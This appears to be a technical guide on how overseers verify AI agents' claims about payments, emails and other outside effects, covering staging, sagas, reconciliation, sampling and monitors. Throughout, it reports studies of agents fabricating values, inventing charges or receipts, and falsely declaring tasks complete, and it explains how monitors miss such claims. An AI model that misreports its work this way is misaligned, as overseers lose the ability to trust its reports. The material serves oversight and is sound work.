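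For each repeat, the harness should record the key, the time, the full response and whether the response included the replay marker. Chargebee and Whop also mark replays, and Chargebee uses its own header, `chargebee-idempotency-replayed`. The charge's creation time is a second clue, since a charge created at 12:10 can't be the one an agent reported at 12:00. On a service with no marker, it may be the only clue.

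A replay is a write, so the overseer should try ordinary reads first and use a replay only if the company still wants the charge. If a colleague cancelled invoice 8841 at 12:05, the replay at 12:10 could take $480 from a customer who owes nothing. A replay also doesn't correct anything the agent did while wrongly treating the charge as complete. If the agent did email a receipt at 12:00, C-204 has a receipt for a payment made ten minutes later, possibly with a made-up charge number.

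## Actions that cannot be checked or repeated: staging, compensation and escalation

The receipt email for C-204 is harder to retry safely or undo than the charge, because the email tool accepts no idempotency key and nobody can recall a sent message. The message can bounce or land in a spam folder even after the tool returns a success response.

If the request to send the receipt times out, the company has four choices:

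| Choice | What speaks for it | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Send it again | The customer very probably gets a receipt | The customer may get two |
| Leave it | The harness adds no second copy | The customer may get none |
| Wait and search the Sent folder | A match shows that the message went out, if the agent can't write to the folder | An empty folder settles nothing while the first request may be in flight |
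| Ask a person | A colleague can phone the customer | It takes time, and the colleague may not answer soon |

The choice depends on what each mistake costs. If *p* is the probability that the first email went out or still will, sending again is cheaper on average when

*p* × (cost of a duplicate) < (1 − *p*) × (cost of a missing email).

At *p* = 90%, sending again is worthwhile if a missing receipt would do the company more than nine times as much harm as a duplicate. That may well be true of a receipt, since a message headed "Copy of receipt 8841" hardly bothers anyone. It is probably false of an order emailed to a supplier, who might ship the goods twice. The overseer should decide before the write whether duplicate receipts are acceptable and, if so, put "at least one receipt" in the postcondition instead of "exactly one". An agent told to send exactly one email should not decide by itself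 to risk sending two.

All four choices come after the timeout. The company has better options before it sends anything.

### Holding an action back until checks pass

Staging means preparing an action and holding it until some check has passed. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a layer between the agent and its tools that does this for a whole task. Cordon sorts what happens during the task into three classes:

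- A **result object** is anything a tool returns or the agent derives from it, such as a list of charges or a summary of that list.
- A **local mutation** is a change to files or settings that Cordon can undo. Cordon makes it in a separate copy, which the agent can read but nobody else sees.
- An **external effect** is an action that outsiders can see, such as an email. Cordon puts it in a queue called the effect outbox, together with its recipient, its content and the results it came from.

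Cordon then checks the task as a whole. Its rule for committing a task *T* is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

*C* stands for the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy, *E* for the external effects, and *W* and *D* for the local writes and deletions. Cordon may commit only if the task satisfies all the constraints in *C*, every external effect is still being held, and every local change can still be undone. It then makes the local changes permanent and releases the emails. If the check fails, it discards the local changes and the emails.

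Checking the whole task catches problems that checking each call separately would miss. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares a Slack message from the summary. Each step is routine, but the message could expose the key. Cordon can block the message because it has recorded that the message was derived from the log through the summary.

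The same chain is useful for C-204, where the overseer could add a rule that holds the receipt until a read confirms the charge `inv-8841-charge`. With the usual lag, the receipt would wait from 12:00:05 until 12:00:45, and it would never be sent if the agent had invented the charge.

Staging creates a new way for the agent to report a false success, because its email call returns while the email is still in the queue. If the response looks like an ordinary success, the agent will report that it emailed the receipt, even though the check may still stop the email. The harness should return "queued" and ask for the final report only after releasing or discarding the email.

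Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that lead an agent into a harmful action, such as sending out a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, including sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 in time, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score probably overstates its effectiveness. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. Approving every flagged action in the 45 workflows raised the average run time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

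None of the 45 workflows tests a lost or delayed effect, although a request can time out like any other once Cordon releases the receipt. After a crash, Cordon does not resend an effect it had already dispatched unless it has evidence that the first dispatch did not complete. Without that evidence, it leaves the case for an audit or a compensating action.

### Outboxes and workflow logs

Ordinary business software uses a similar technique, the transactional outbox. Suppose the billing company must mark invoice 8841 as paid in its database and have the mail service send the receipt. A program that does these one after the other can crash in between and never send the receipt. With an outbox, the program writes "invoice 8841 is paid" and "send receipt 8841" to its database in one transaction, so the database stores both or neither. A second program, the relay, reads the outbox and sends the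 emails.

The company can no longer forget the receipt, but the relay still has two things to do, and it can crash between them:

- If it sends the email first and then marks the entry as sent, a crash in between leaves the entry open. After restarting, the relay sends the receipt again.
- If it marks the entry first and then sends the email, a crash in between leaves the entry closed, and the receipt never goes out.

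The relay can't safely send first, because the mail service can't take part in the database's transaction. If the service enforced idempotency keys, the relay could safely send first and retry with the same key.

Durable workflow engines, such as Temporal and AWS Step Functions, have the same limit. They log each completed step so that a program can resume after a crash. But if a crash comes after the email is sent but before the step is logged, the log looks the same as if the step had never run. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a local record can't supply the duplicate check that the receiving service lacks. They also ran an existing workflow program on a step that took effect and then raised an error. The program set the step aside for manual review and did not run it again, which is the right default for an email to a supplier.

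### Undoing earlier steps

If a company can't hold an action back, it may be able to counteract it later. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes the standard scheme, which splits a long database job into a sequence of short transactions so that it doesn't block other work. The database guarantees that either all the transactions complete or compensating transactions run to amend the partial result.

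Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply sagas to groups of AI agents. Each step *T*ᵢ has a compensating step *C*ᵢ. For a hotel booking, *C*ᵢ is the cancellation. If step *j* fails, the system runs

*C*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₂, …, *C*₁,

which undoes the completed steps in reverse order. The system also records which steps depend on which, so that it can work out what a failure affects.

The sequence begins at *C*ⱼ₋₁ on the assumption that the failed step did nothing, which may be wrong after a timeout. Suppose step 1 issues invoice 8841, step 2 charges the card, and the charge times out. A saga that treats the timeout as a failure cancels the invoice but does not reverse the charge, so C-204 may pay $480 on a cancelled invoice. Adding a refund as *C*₂ does not help if the charge is still in flight, because there is nothing to refund when *C*₂ runs and the charge goes through afterwards.

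Chang and Geng's experiments don't cover this case. They used planning puzzles, such as getting a family to Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay, without connecting to any real outside services. The models they compared date from March 2025 or earlier.

A successful refund doesn't erase the charge. According to arc42's *saga pattern*, a reference page on software design, audit records remain after compensation, as do intermediate states that others have already observed. C-204 may have had another payment declined before the refund arrived. The refund is also a write that can time out, and "refund requested" doesn't prove that it took effect, so it needs its own identifier, postcondition and read-back.

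The arc42 page divides the steps of a saga into three kinds. A compensatable step has an action that undoes it. After the pivot step, the task can only go forward. The steps after the pivot must be retriable, meaning the company can repeat them until they succeed. If the company treats the charge as the pivot, the receipt must be retriable. Without an idempotency key, the receipt is retriable only if the company has decided that a second copy is acceptable.

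### Combining holding and undoing

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine the two approaches. Their software treats each effect according to whether it can wait and whether anyone can undo it:

| Effect | Example | During the task | If the task succeeds | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A hotel booking | Runs at once | Stands | Atomix cancels it |
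| Bufferable | A write to a local file | Waits | Runs | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | An email | Waits | Runs | Atomix discards it |

Atomix settles a task only after the orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agents, confirms that no earlier work on the same records can still arrive. After a timeout, the orchestrator can't reliably confirm this unless the service limits how long a request can stay in flight, so Atomix doesn't solve the problem of late charges.

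In one experiment, the agent prepared an email and the task then failed in one of five ways, such as a tool error, a timeout or a decision based on outdated data. The email should not have gone out. Mohammadi and colleagues counted how many of 500 such emails left anyway:

| Method | Wrongly sent emails, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Return to a saved state and replay | 200 |
| Saga | 400 |
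| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

Two other methods that hold emails back also scored zero, so the result comes more from holding the email than from Atomix in particular. Atomix needed 17 lines of code per tool, compared with 30 and 50 for the other two. Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. The last row shows that the result depends heavily on the reversibility entry in the tool contract, so the model should not be able to influence that entry.

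Holding can't protect a task that has two irreversible effects. Suppose the agent must email the receipt to C-204 and a notice to the company's accountant. Atomix releases one email and then the other, so if the second fails permanently, the first has already been sent. Mohammadi and colleagues call this a partial commit, which Atomix reports to the operator. They note that no software above the tools can prevent it, because mail servers and most other services have no way to commit jointly. They also don't claim that Atomix makes each effect happen exactly once if there is a crash.

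Models need this kind of support because an agent that does a task well can still be bad at recovering when something goes wrong. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents ran each task once normally and once with an injected fault, for 2,880 pairs of runs. They completed 83.5% of the normal runs but recovered in 39.0% of the faulty ones. Among tasks that the agent could complete without a fault, idempotency keys raised recovery only from 42.8% with plain retries to 53.5%.

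### A task with a doubtful second step

Suppose an agent has to issue invoice 8841, charge customer C-204 $480 and email the receipt. The invoice exists, but the harness mistakenly sent the charge without an idempotency key, and the request timed out. The payment service doesn't specify how long a request can stay in flight, and a search finds no charge. The request may be lost or still in flight, or the charge may have committed but not yet appear in search results.

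The agent can't tell which of these is true, so it may take a step only if the step does no harm in any of them:

| Possible next step | If the request was lost | If it is in flight | If the charge committed | May it proceed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email the receipt | Receipt for a payment that never happened | Receipt before the payment | Correct | No |
| Charge again | One charge | Two charges | Two charges | No |
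| Cancel the invoice | No harm | C-204 pays a cancelled invoice | C-204 has paid a cancelled invoice | No |
| Email "We are still confirming your payment" | True | True | True | Yes, if the company permits it |
| Update C-204's postal address | No harm | No harm | No harm | Yes |
| Search again | No harm | No harm | No harm | Yes |

The receipt has to wait because it depends on the charge. The invoice has to stay because the charge depends on it. Zhu and colleagues similarly restrict undoing a step while a later step that relies on it exists or may still be pending. The status email can't be undone either, but it can be sent because it is true in all three cases. A harness that stopped everything at the first timeout would needlessly leave the postal address wrong.

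New evidence can rule out cases in the table. If a webhook reports the charge, only the committed case remains and the agent can send the receipt. If the payment company confirms that it dropped the request and will never run it, the agent can charge again, this time with an idempotency key.

### Choosing the next safe step by program

Zhu and colleagues' recovery planner does this reasoning automatically, using its set of hidden states that fit the evidence. It can query, write, wait, compensate or hand the task to a person. Before allowing an action, it works out for each state what would happen with and without the action once all pending requests finish. It forbids the action if, in even one state, the action would add a duplicate, an out-of-order step, an unauthorised effect or an improper compensation.

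The planner ranks the remaining actions first by their chance of finishing the task with proof, then by how many obligations they meet, then by lowest cost. It certifies a task as complete only if the goal holds in every state that is still possible and will keep holding as pending requests arrive.

It is less clear how much the planning itself contributes. In a test with 37 simulated cases, the planner and three simpler policies each completed 28 safely. One of the simpler policies followed fixed rules for checking, waiting and retrying. All four used the same safety check and had the same information about possible outcomes. The planner spent 188 units of simulated fees, compared with 191 to 195 for the others, but took 9.5 seconds of computing to choose its actions, while the others took about 0.14 seconds each. A company could reasonably start with fixed rules.

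In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues gave the planner's advice to two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash. Each model worked on 29 cases twice, once with the evidence in the prompt and once with the planner's recommended next action added. The safety check blocked unsafe proposals in both conditions.

| | Evidence only | Evidence and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks certified complete | 9 of 58 | 30 of 58 |
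| Actions the models proposed | 399 | 272 |
| Unsafe proposals blocked | 317 | 123 |
| False claims of completion | 218 | 76 |

The advice clearly helped these models, which on their own kept declaring unfinished tasks complete. But Zhu and colleagues did not try advice from the fixed rules. Those rules had matched the planner in the first test, so their advice might have worked just as well. Larger models might also need less help.

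Both tests assume that the planner has a complete list of the delays a request might have and of how every further attempt might turn out. Real payment and mail services rarely supply anything like this. If the list stops at ten minutes and a charge takes two hours, the planner may allow a retry that charges C-204 twice, possibly without any warning that the list was incomplete. When a delay is marked as unknown, the planner won't certify the task, however long it waits. A charge with no key and no in-flight limit would therefore go to a person.

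### When to hand over to a person

The harness should hand over to a person when no permitted action can settle the outcome before the customer or the company needs an answer. It should also hand over after a partial commit, or when something happens that the tool contract rules out, such as a charge that appears after the supposed in-flight limit. It doesn't need to hand over when a mistake would do little harm and the company has already chosen a default, such as sending a marked copy of the receipt.

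A program should make this decision, because models in LIMBO often relied on an empty search result when they should have asked for help. If nobody answers by the deadline, the program has to keep the charge blocked and the case open.

A colleague can help only by consulting a source that the agent lacks. The simulated operator in LIMBO could look up the truth, but a real colleague has to phone the payment company, inspect the bank settlement or ask the customer. Zhu and colleagues list what a handover should contain. For the charge without a key, it could look like this:

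| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Requests sent | $480 charge to C-204 for invoice 8841, identifier inv-8841-charge, no key; sent at 12:00:00, timed out at 12:00:30 |
| Known effects | Invoice 8841 issued; receipt not sent |
| Still possible | The request is lost or in flight, or the charge committed and is not visible |
| Still to do | Exactly one charge, then the receipt |
| Permitted now | Search again, contact the payment company, send the status email |
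| Used so far | 19 searches in one hour |

A message that asks only "The charge failed. Retry?" would hide the two possibilities in which a retry costs the customer another $480.

While the colleague investigates, the harness has to block further attempts at the charge, or the agent and the colleague may both make it. The colleague's approval should also be narrow. Cordon's rules tie an approval to one action, one recipient and one time window. Under such rules, permission to charge C-204 again for invoice 8841 before 15:00 would not cover another invoice or the same charge the next day.

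The open case also has to outlast the agent's session. Otherwise, in its next session, the agent will find an unpaid invoice, have no record of the doubtful charge, and charge the card. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, found more research on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing or recovering it. The survey counts an agent's outside commitments among the things that must remain traceable.

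### "Outcome unknown" as a final report

The agent's final report needs to allow "unknown" as well as "completed" and "failed", as the verifier does. Otherwise, an agent that can't tell whether its action took effect has to guess, and if it wrongly reports "completed", the case is closed with the invoice still unpaid.

An agent can be right to leave a task unresolved even when its action worked. In one of Zhu and colleagues' simulated cases, the action had taken effect, but the service offered no way to query it, and the evidence also fitted a lost or pending request. All the policies left the task unresolved, which lowered their completion scores, although a claim of success would have been a lucky guess. Training or grading agents on completion alone therefore rewards guessing in such cases.

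The report should give each write its own status, since the outcome of one may be certain while another's is not. For this task, it could read: "Invoice 8841 was issued. The outcome of the $480 charge to C-204 is unknown. The request was sent at 12:00:00 and timed out at 12:00:30, and no charge was visible at 13:00. The receipt has not been sent. Billing has the case and will check again at 15:00."

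An agent could also report "unknown" to hide that it never did the work. The harness can prevent this by accepting that status only if its own log contains the request and the verifier returned "unknown". If the log has no entry for the charge, the correct status is "not attempted".

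## Checking many actions: reconciliation, sampling and automatic monitors

An overseer can follow one doubtful charge by hand, but a busy billing agent may report hundreds a day. Accountants handle this volume by reconciliation. They compare two independently kept lists of the same transactions, such as a company's books and its bank statement, and look into every entry that is missing from one or differs between them. An overseer has three lists to compare: what the agent reported, what the harness sent, and what the outside services did.

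### Reconciling reports with records

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split every report into single writes, each with its operation identifier. "I charged customer C-204 $480 and emailed the receipt" becomes two claims.
2. Look up each identifier in the harness log.
3. Export all the service's records for the period, including those the agent never mentioned, and match them by the same identifier.
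4. Leave a claim with no visible effect as pending until its deadline.
5. Sort what doesn't match into missing, duplicated, altered and unclaimed effects.

The invented ledger below shows a reconciliation at 14:00, with a deadline of two minutes after sending. Each invoice is for the amount the agent reported.

| Operation | Agent's report | Harness log | Service's records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
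| inv-8841-charge | Charged $480 | Sent 12:00:00, timeout | One charge of $480 | Match |
| inv-8841-receipt | Emailed | No entry | No delivery | Missing, never sent |
| inv-8842-charge | Charged $75 | Sent 12:10:00, timeout | None | Missing, overdue |
| inv-8843-charge | Charged $120 | Sent 13:59:10, success | None | Pending until 14:01:10 |
| inv-8844-charge | Charged $90 | Sent once, success | Two charges of $90 | Duplicated |
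| inv-8845-charge | Charged $840 | Sent as $480, success | One charge of $480 | Altered |
| inv-8846-charge | "Not charged yet" | Sent 13:20:00, success | One charge of $150 | Unclaimed |
| None | None | No entry | One charge of $60, no identifier | Unclaimed, made outside the harness |

Only the receipt is clearly made up. The $75 charge may be lost or late, and the network may have delivered the $90 request twice. For invoice 8845, the log shows that the amount was already wrong when the request left the harness, so the agent made the mistake, not the payment company.

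Comparing only the totals would hide much of the discrepancy. The agent reported $1,605 in charges and the service recorded $1,350, a gap of $255. The differences in individual rows add up to $855, but they partly cancel in the totals because the agent's figure is too high in some rows and too low in others.

An overseer who looks up only the actions the agent claimed will never find the last two rows. The $60 charge could be a colleague's, or a sign that somebody else has the payment key. The $150 charge fits a mistake that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, all of which often reported finished tasks as unfinished.

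The overseer should match by identifier, not date. A request sent ten seconds before midnight may commit after midnight, and a day-by-day comparison would then show a missing charge on one day and an unmatched one on the next. Overdue rows also have to stay open in later runs, because the $75 charge could still appear tomorrow.

### What a check of the calls misses

An overseer might want to stop after the second step because the harness log is quick to search. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested how unreliable valid calls and plausible replies can be as signs of finished work. ThinkingBox, a simulated workplace they developed at Microsoft with several universities, has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and IT and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempted each task 20 times, starting each time from a fresh copy of the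 databases.

At the end of a run, a program checks the final records and any side effects. On 30 tasks, it also checks the agent's last message. The run passes only if every check does, so an agent that issues a correct refund still fails if it also changes another customer's order. In a post about the project, Microsoft gives the example of an agent that confirmed a guest's special request while the booking's field for such requests was still empty.

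Li, Ko and colleagues then sorted the failed runs of 14 models by their main visible problem:

| Problem | Average share of failures | What the call log would contain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup | 79.9% | Usually the error or the empty result |
| A write succeeded but left the wrong state | 10.3% | An ordinary success |
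| The agent left the user's request incomplete or contradicted itself | 7.0% | Attempted actions |
| The agent never made a necessary write | 2.9% | No write |

The log would be a better guide than the agent's closing message, because most failures showed some visible sign of trouble. But agents also recover from errors and finish the task, so an error in the log doesn't prove failure. The log also can't reveal the failures in the second row, since a successful call that updates the wrong record looks normal. Those made up 2% of failures for Claude Opus 5 and 28% for o3-pro, an older model.

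Duplicates can go undetected in the same way. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes a run on a simulated customer system in which the agent completed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply was acceptable and it had made the required calls in the right order, so the run passed three kinds of check. But a check of the customer's record found 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Across the 16 systems tested, 650 runs passed the check on the reply but failed the full set of checks.

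An overseer learns the most by checking both the transcript and the final state. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, gave a language model read access to the systems an agent had changed and asked it to look for harm. In two test environments, a judge that read only the transcript found 53% of confirmed harms. Adding the verdicts of the judge that read the state raised this to 94%. In a third environment the gain was smaller, from 67% to 77%.

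State checks help some models more than others. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), checking postconditions reduced incorrect final claims by about 28 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs. It made no difference for one GPT model, which already avoided these false claims by reporting cautiously.

These tests control the databases completely, and in ThinkingBox only the agent can change them. In a live company, colleagues and customers change records too, so the overseer needs the operation identifiers as well as the final state to tell who made a change.

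### How many claims to sample

A program can reconcile every charge if the payment service exports its records. Other checks need a person, who might have to phone a supplier to ask whether an order arrived. When checks need a person, the overseer can check a random sample of claims and estimate what share of all claims is false.

Suppose the overseer checks 299 randomly chosen claims and finds that all of them are true. If 1% of all claims were false, the chance of drawing 299 true ones in a row would be

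0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 4.95%.

If more than 1% were false, the chance would be even smaller. A clean sample of 299 therefore supports the statement "under 1% of claims are false" at 95% confidence, meaning that an overseer who follows the rule will accept a set with 1% or more false claims at most 5% of the time. A sample of 298 is slightly too small, because 0.99²⁹⁸ is 5.004%.

Showing that the false share is below *p* takes about 3/*p* clean checks. For example, showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. For the related problem of finding rare items, *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) proves that the number of checks must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p* without a useful signal of where to look.

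If one claim in a sample of 299 is false, the overseer can conclude only that the rate of false claims is under about 1.6%, and can't simply draw a few more claims and continue. To allow for one false claim and still conclude that the rate is under 1%, the overseer has to plan for 473 checks from the start.

A clean sample limits the rate of false claims but does not show that there are none. If the agent made 10,000 claims, a rate "under 1%" could still mean 99 false ones. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how many checks it takes to trust a whole batch. Suppose a batch is equally likely to contain no false claims or exactly two. To be 80% sure that the batch has no false claims, the overseer has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, and find no errors. When errors are few, the number of checks needed grows with the batch, and an overseer who needs every charge to be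 right has to reconcile them all.

A sample can also miss false claims concentrated in one type of action. If refunds make up 2% of claims, a sample of 299 contains about six. Even if all six are true, up to 39% of refund claims could be false at 95% confidence. Failures do seem to cluster in particular tasks. In ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of all runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 47.5%. An overseer should therefore sample each type of action separately.

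### Why early sampling spoils the estimate

Suppose that 1% of claims are false and the overseer checks 299 claims so soon that only 90% of the real effects are visible. About 3 searches will find nothing because nothing happened, and about 30 because the effects aren't visible yet. An overseer who counts all 33 as false will estimate that 11% of claims are false.

Replacing the 33 unresolved claims with newly drawn ones is worse. A charge that never happened can never become visible, so the overseer will discard every claim with a missing charge and find none in the final sample, even if the agent invented half of its claims. The overseer has to sample claims that are already past their deadline, or keep the original 299 and wait.

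Some real effects appear only after the deadline. If 99% appear in time, the chance that a sample of 299 real charges will all have appeared by then is only about 5%. Even an honest agent's sample would almost always contain at least one overdue claim. The overseer has to follow up on overdue claims and, if some can't be resolved, report the estimate as a range, with one end counting the unresolved claims as true and the other counting them as false. An overseer who only wants the rate of invented calls can check the harness log immediately.

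### Which claims to check first

Random checks are the right way to estimate an error rate, but an overseer who wants to prevent damage should first check the actions where an error would do the most harm. *CASEL* (2026) describes a system that decides which of an agent's actions may run without further checks. It multiplies the estimated probability of an error, *p*, by the estimated harm, *c*, and gives priority for running unchecked to the actions with the lowest *p* × *c*. Averaged over different shares of unchecked actions, this halved the harm from those actions compared with ranking by *p* alone.

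The same ranking works for checks after the fact. A $480 charge with a 5% chance of being false has an expected loss of $24. A $12,000 order to a supplier with a 1% chance of being false has an expected loss of $120, so the overseer should check it first even though it is less likely to be false. The ranking depends on accurate estimates. When the researchers halved the estimates of error or of harm, harm rose, but it stayed lower than with the uncertainty-only method at the same cost.

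Some errors don't affect the outcome of a task. In one case from *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents that receive wrong data, the average time customers spent watching a video was 64 seconds in one version and 77 in the other. The agent only had to know whether the average exceeded 60, so the result was the same. Errors in values that occurred early in a task did the most damage. *BRA-Audit* (2026) likewise treats a result as more worth checking when more later steps depend on it. In the running case, the charge should be checked before the receipt, because the receipt is correct only if the charge went through.

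Uncertainty is a weaker guide to what needs checking than it seems. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when several agents vote on an answer, using a narrow majority as the reason to check it requires evidence about how often the majority and the checker are wrong. If all the agents searched the same out-of-date index, they could all agree on a wrong answer.

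A check also has to be worth its cost. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives a rule for an agent deciding whether to act on stored information, and the same rule fits an overseer deciding whether to act on a claim. Suppose the company ships goods once C-204 has paid. Let

- *p* = 10% be the chance that the claim is false,
- θ = $480 be the loss from shipping without payment,
- κ = $30 be the cost of holding the order back, and
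- *r* = 90% be the chance that the check gives the right answer.

Without a check, shipping costs $48 on average and holding costs $30, so the company should hold the order. The check returns "paid" with probability π = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After that answer, the chance that the claim is false falls to *p*⁺ = 0.01/0.82, or 1.2%. The check is worth buying if it costs less than

π(κ − θ*p*⁺) = 0.82 × ($30 − $5.85) ≈ $19.80.

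The rule has an upper limit. If the goods were worth more than κ/*p*⁺, here $2,460, the company would hold the order even after a result of "paid", because too much risk would remain. Running the check would waste money because it couldn't change the decision, so the overseer needs a more reliable check for larger orders.

Repeating a check doesn't always make it more reliable. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models checks that may depend on the same faulty tool as the work they examine. If the agent and the overseer both search a lagging index, the second search adds very little evidence.

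The overseer should keep these targeted checks out of the random sample, because they are concentrated on risky claims and would distort the estimated rate.

### A monitor that compares answers with tool outputs

Reconciliation finds errors after the agent has reported. A monitor is a program that watches the agent and can flag a problem before the agent's answer goes out. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built a monitor and tested it on agents whose tools were deliberately made to fail.

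The agents worked with real files, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. There were 30 tasks, such as adding up revenue from a table, and nine kinds of fault, including timeouts, refused permission, locked databases and truncated results. Four agents produced 2,100 runs with a planned fault. A judge model compared each final answer with the known correct one and labelled it correct, fabricated or an honest failure. "Fabricated" covers any wrong or unsupported value the agent stated as fact, so it is broader than an invented call.

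| Agent | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 17.3% | 45.6% | 37.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 got nearly as many answers right as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. The kind of fault mattered even more than the model. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs with a truncated result, compared with 15.3% of runs where the system refused permission, when they usually admitted failure. In one case, a file read returned half the rows, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. In almost a third of the truncation runs, the planned fault never occurred or changed nothing, so the fabrication rate when data really was truncated is probably higher than 38%.

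Kaynar and colleagues found that, in runs with lasting faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call more often were less likely to fabricate. Those that retried three or more times fabricated 7% of the time, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. When data was truncated or garbled, agents rarely repeated the call, because nothing looked wrong, a pattern the researchers call silent ingestion.

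A test that changed only what the faulty tool returned confirmed that the returned data affects fabrication. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after a clear refusal. Billing agents risk the same error after an out-of-date search, which also returns a valid but empty result. An instruction never to make up values reduced fabrication overall, from 17.3% to 13.7%, but not after truncated data, where an agent that hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to think the instruction applies.

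The monitor has two parts. Once an error has appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and can send the agent a correction, up to five times per run. The second part checks the final answer:

1. For totals, averages and counts, a program recalculates the result from the rows the agent retrieved and objects if it differs.
2. A program looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and objects if none of them appears there.
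3. If the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to restate its result.
4. For the remaining answers, the model judges only whether the agent answered a different question from the one it received.

An early version simply asked the model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 concerned wrong answers and 39 concerned correct ones. The model had no way to verify the answers, a weakness that Advani's judges shared. Moving most of the work into code gave much better results:

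| Outcome | No monitor | Monitor without step 4 | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Fabricated after a truncated result | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

The monitor acted least often on truncated data. It never acted in 224 of 324 such runs, because a truncated result contains no error message. The $32,000 total would also pass the recalculation, because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

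A stale search result has the same effect. If the agent searches for C-204's charges at 12:00:05, gets an empty list and reports that the customer hasn't paid, the tool output supports the statement. The monitor could also miss the invented charge in the running case, because step 2 flags a claim only if none of its main values appears in any output, and the agent may have read "$480" on invoice 8841. Matching the claim to a logged charge request would catch the invented charge.

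Some checks test the tool output itself. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) presents SilentGuard, which looks for successful responses that don't answer the request, for example because the service ignored a filter or capped a total. It withholds values that fail its most reliable checks and tells the agent which other tool could redo the step. A harness can test a filter by counting the charges that match it, those that don't, and all charges, since the first two counts should add up to the third. This can't detect lag, because if all three counts come from the same old copy, they will add up correctly without the new charge.

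### The cost of false accusations

Automatic checks sometimes fail correct work. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that design mechanical parts, with a program grading the results. Excluding one ambiguous task, a human expert reviewed 62 verdicts and overturned 4. In all 4, the program had failed a correct part. Three of them had counted as silent failures, where an agent wrongly claims success. Automatic checks can also be too lenient. When the researchers regraded all 519 attempts, 18 verdicts changed from pass to fail.

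The monitor built by Kaynar and colleagues reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrications by 6.9 percentage points, but it also reduced correct answers by 5.7 points. The recalculation step sometimes misinterpreted the task and rejected a correct answer. The harm was limited because the agent could revise and resubmit its answer, and it would have been greater if the monitor had blocked answers outright.

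In eventually consistent systems, the most common cause of false accusations will probably be mistaking a delay for a failure. Mansoor and colleagues warn that an overly strict verifier can trigger an unnecessary retry, which may charge the customer twice. Such a verifier can also give an honest agent a bad record. If 1% of reported effects never appear and 99% of real ones meet the deadline, an overseer who marked every overdue claim as invented would be wrong in roughly half of those cases or more.

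Such marks could also teach the wrong lesson. Suppose a charge times out and there is an 80% chance that it went through. The agent can report "charged", which brings a penalty *L* if it turns out to be false, or "outcome unknown", which brings a penalty *U*. Honesty costs less only if

*U* < 0.2 × *L*.

If the company penalizes an unresolved case as heavily as a false claim, the agent always does better by reporting "charged" than by leaving the case open. An employee whose manager counts open cases against them has the same reason to close a case too early. This argument about incentives has not been tested experimentally, and neither has the similar suspicion that Smyth and colleagues had about graders in training.

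The overseer can reduce the risk by recording inventions, unsupported claims and delays separately. An agent that accurately reports a timeout has done its job, so the delay belongs in the payment service's record. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), which tests automatic audits of agents' transcripts, recommends that a person review the original transcript before any decision with serious consequences. For the receipt missing from the ledger, that person should first confirm that the harness was logging every write at noon, because a gap in the log would make an email the agent did send look like an invention.
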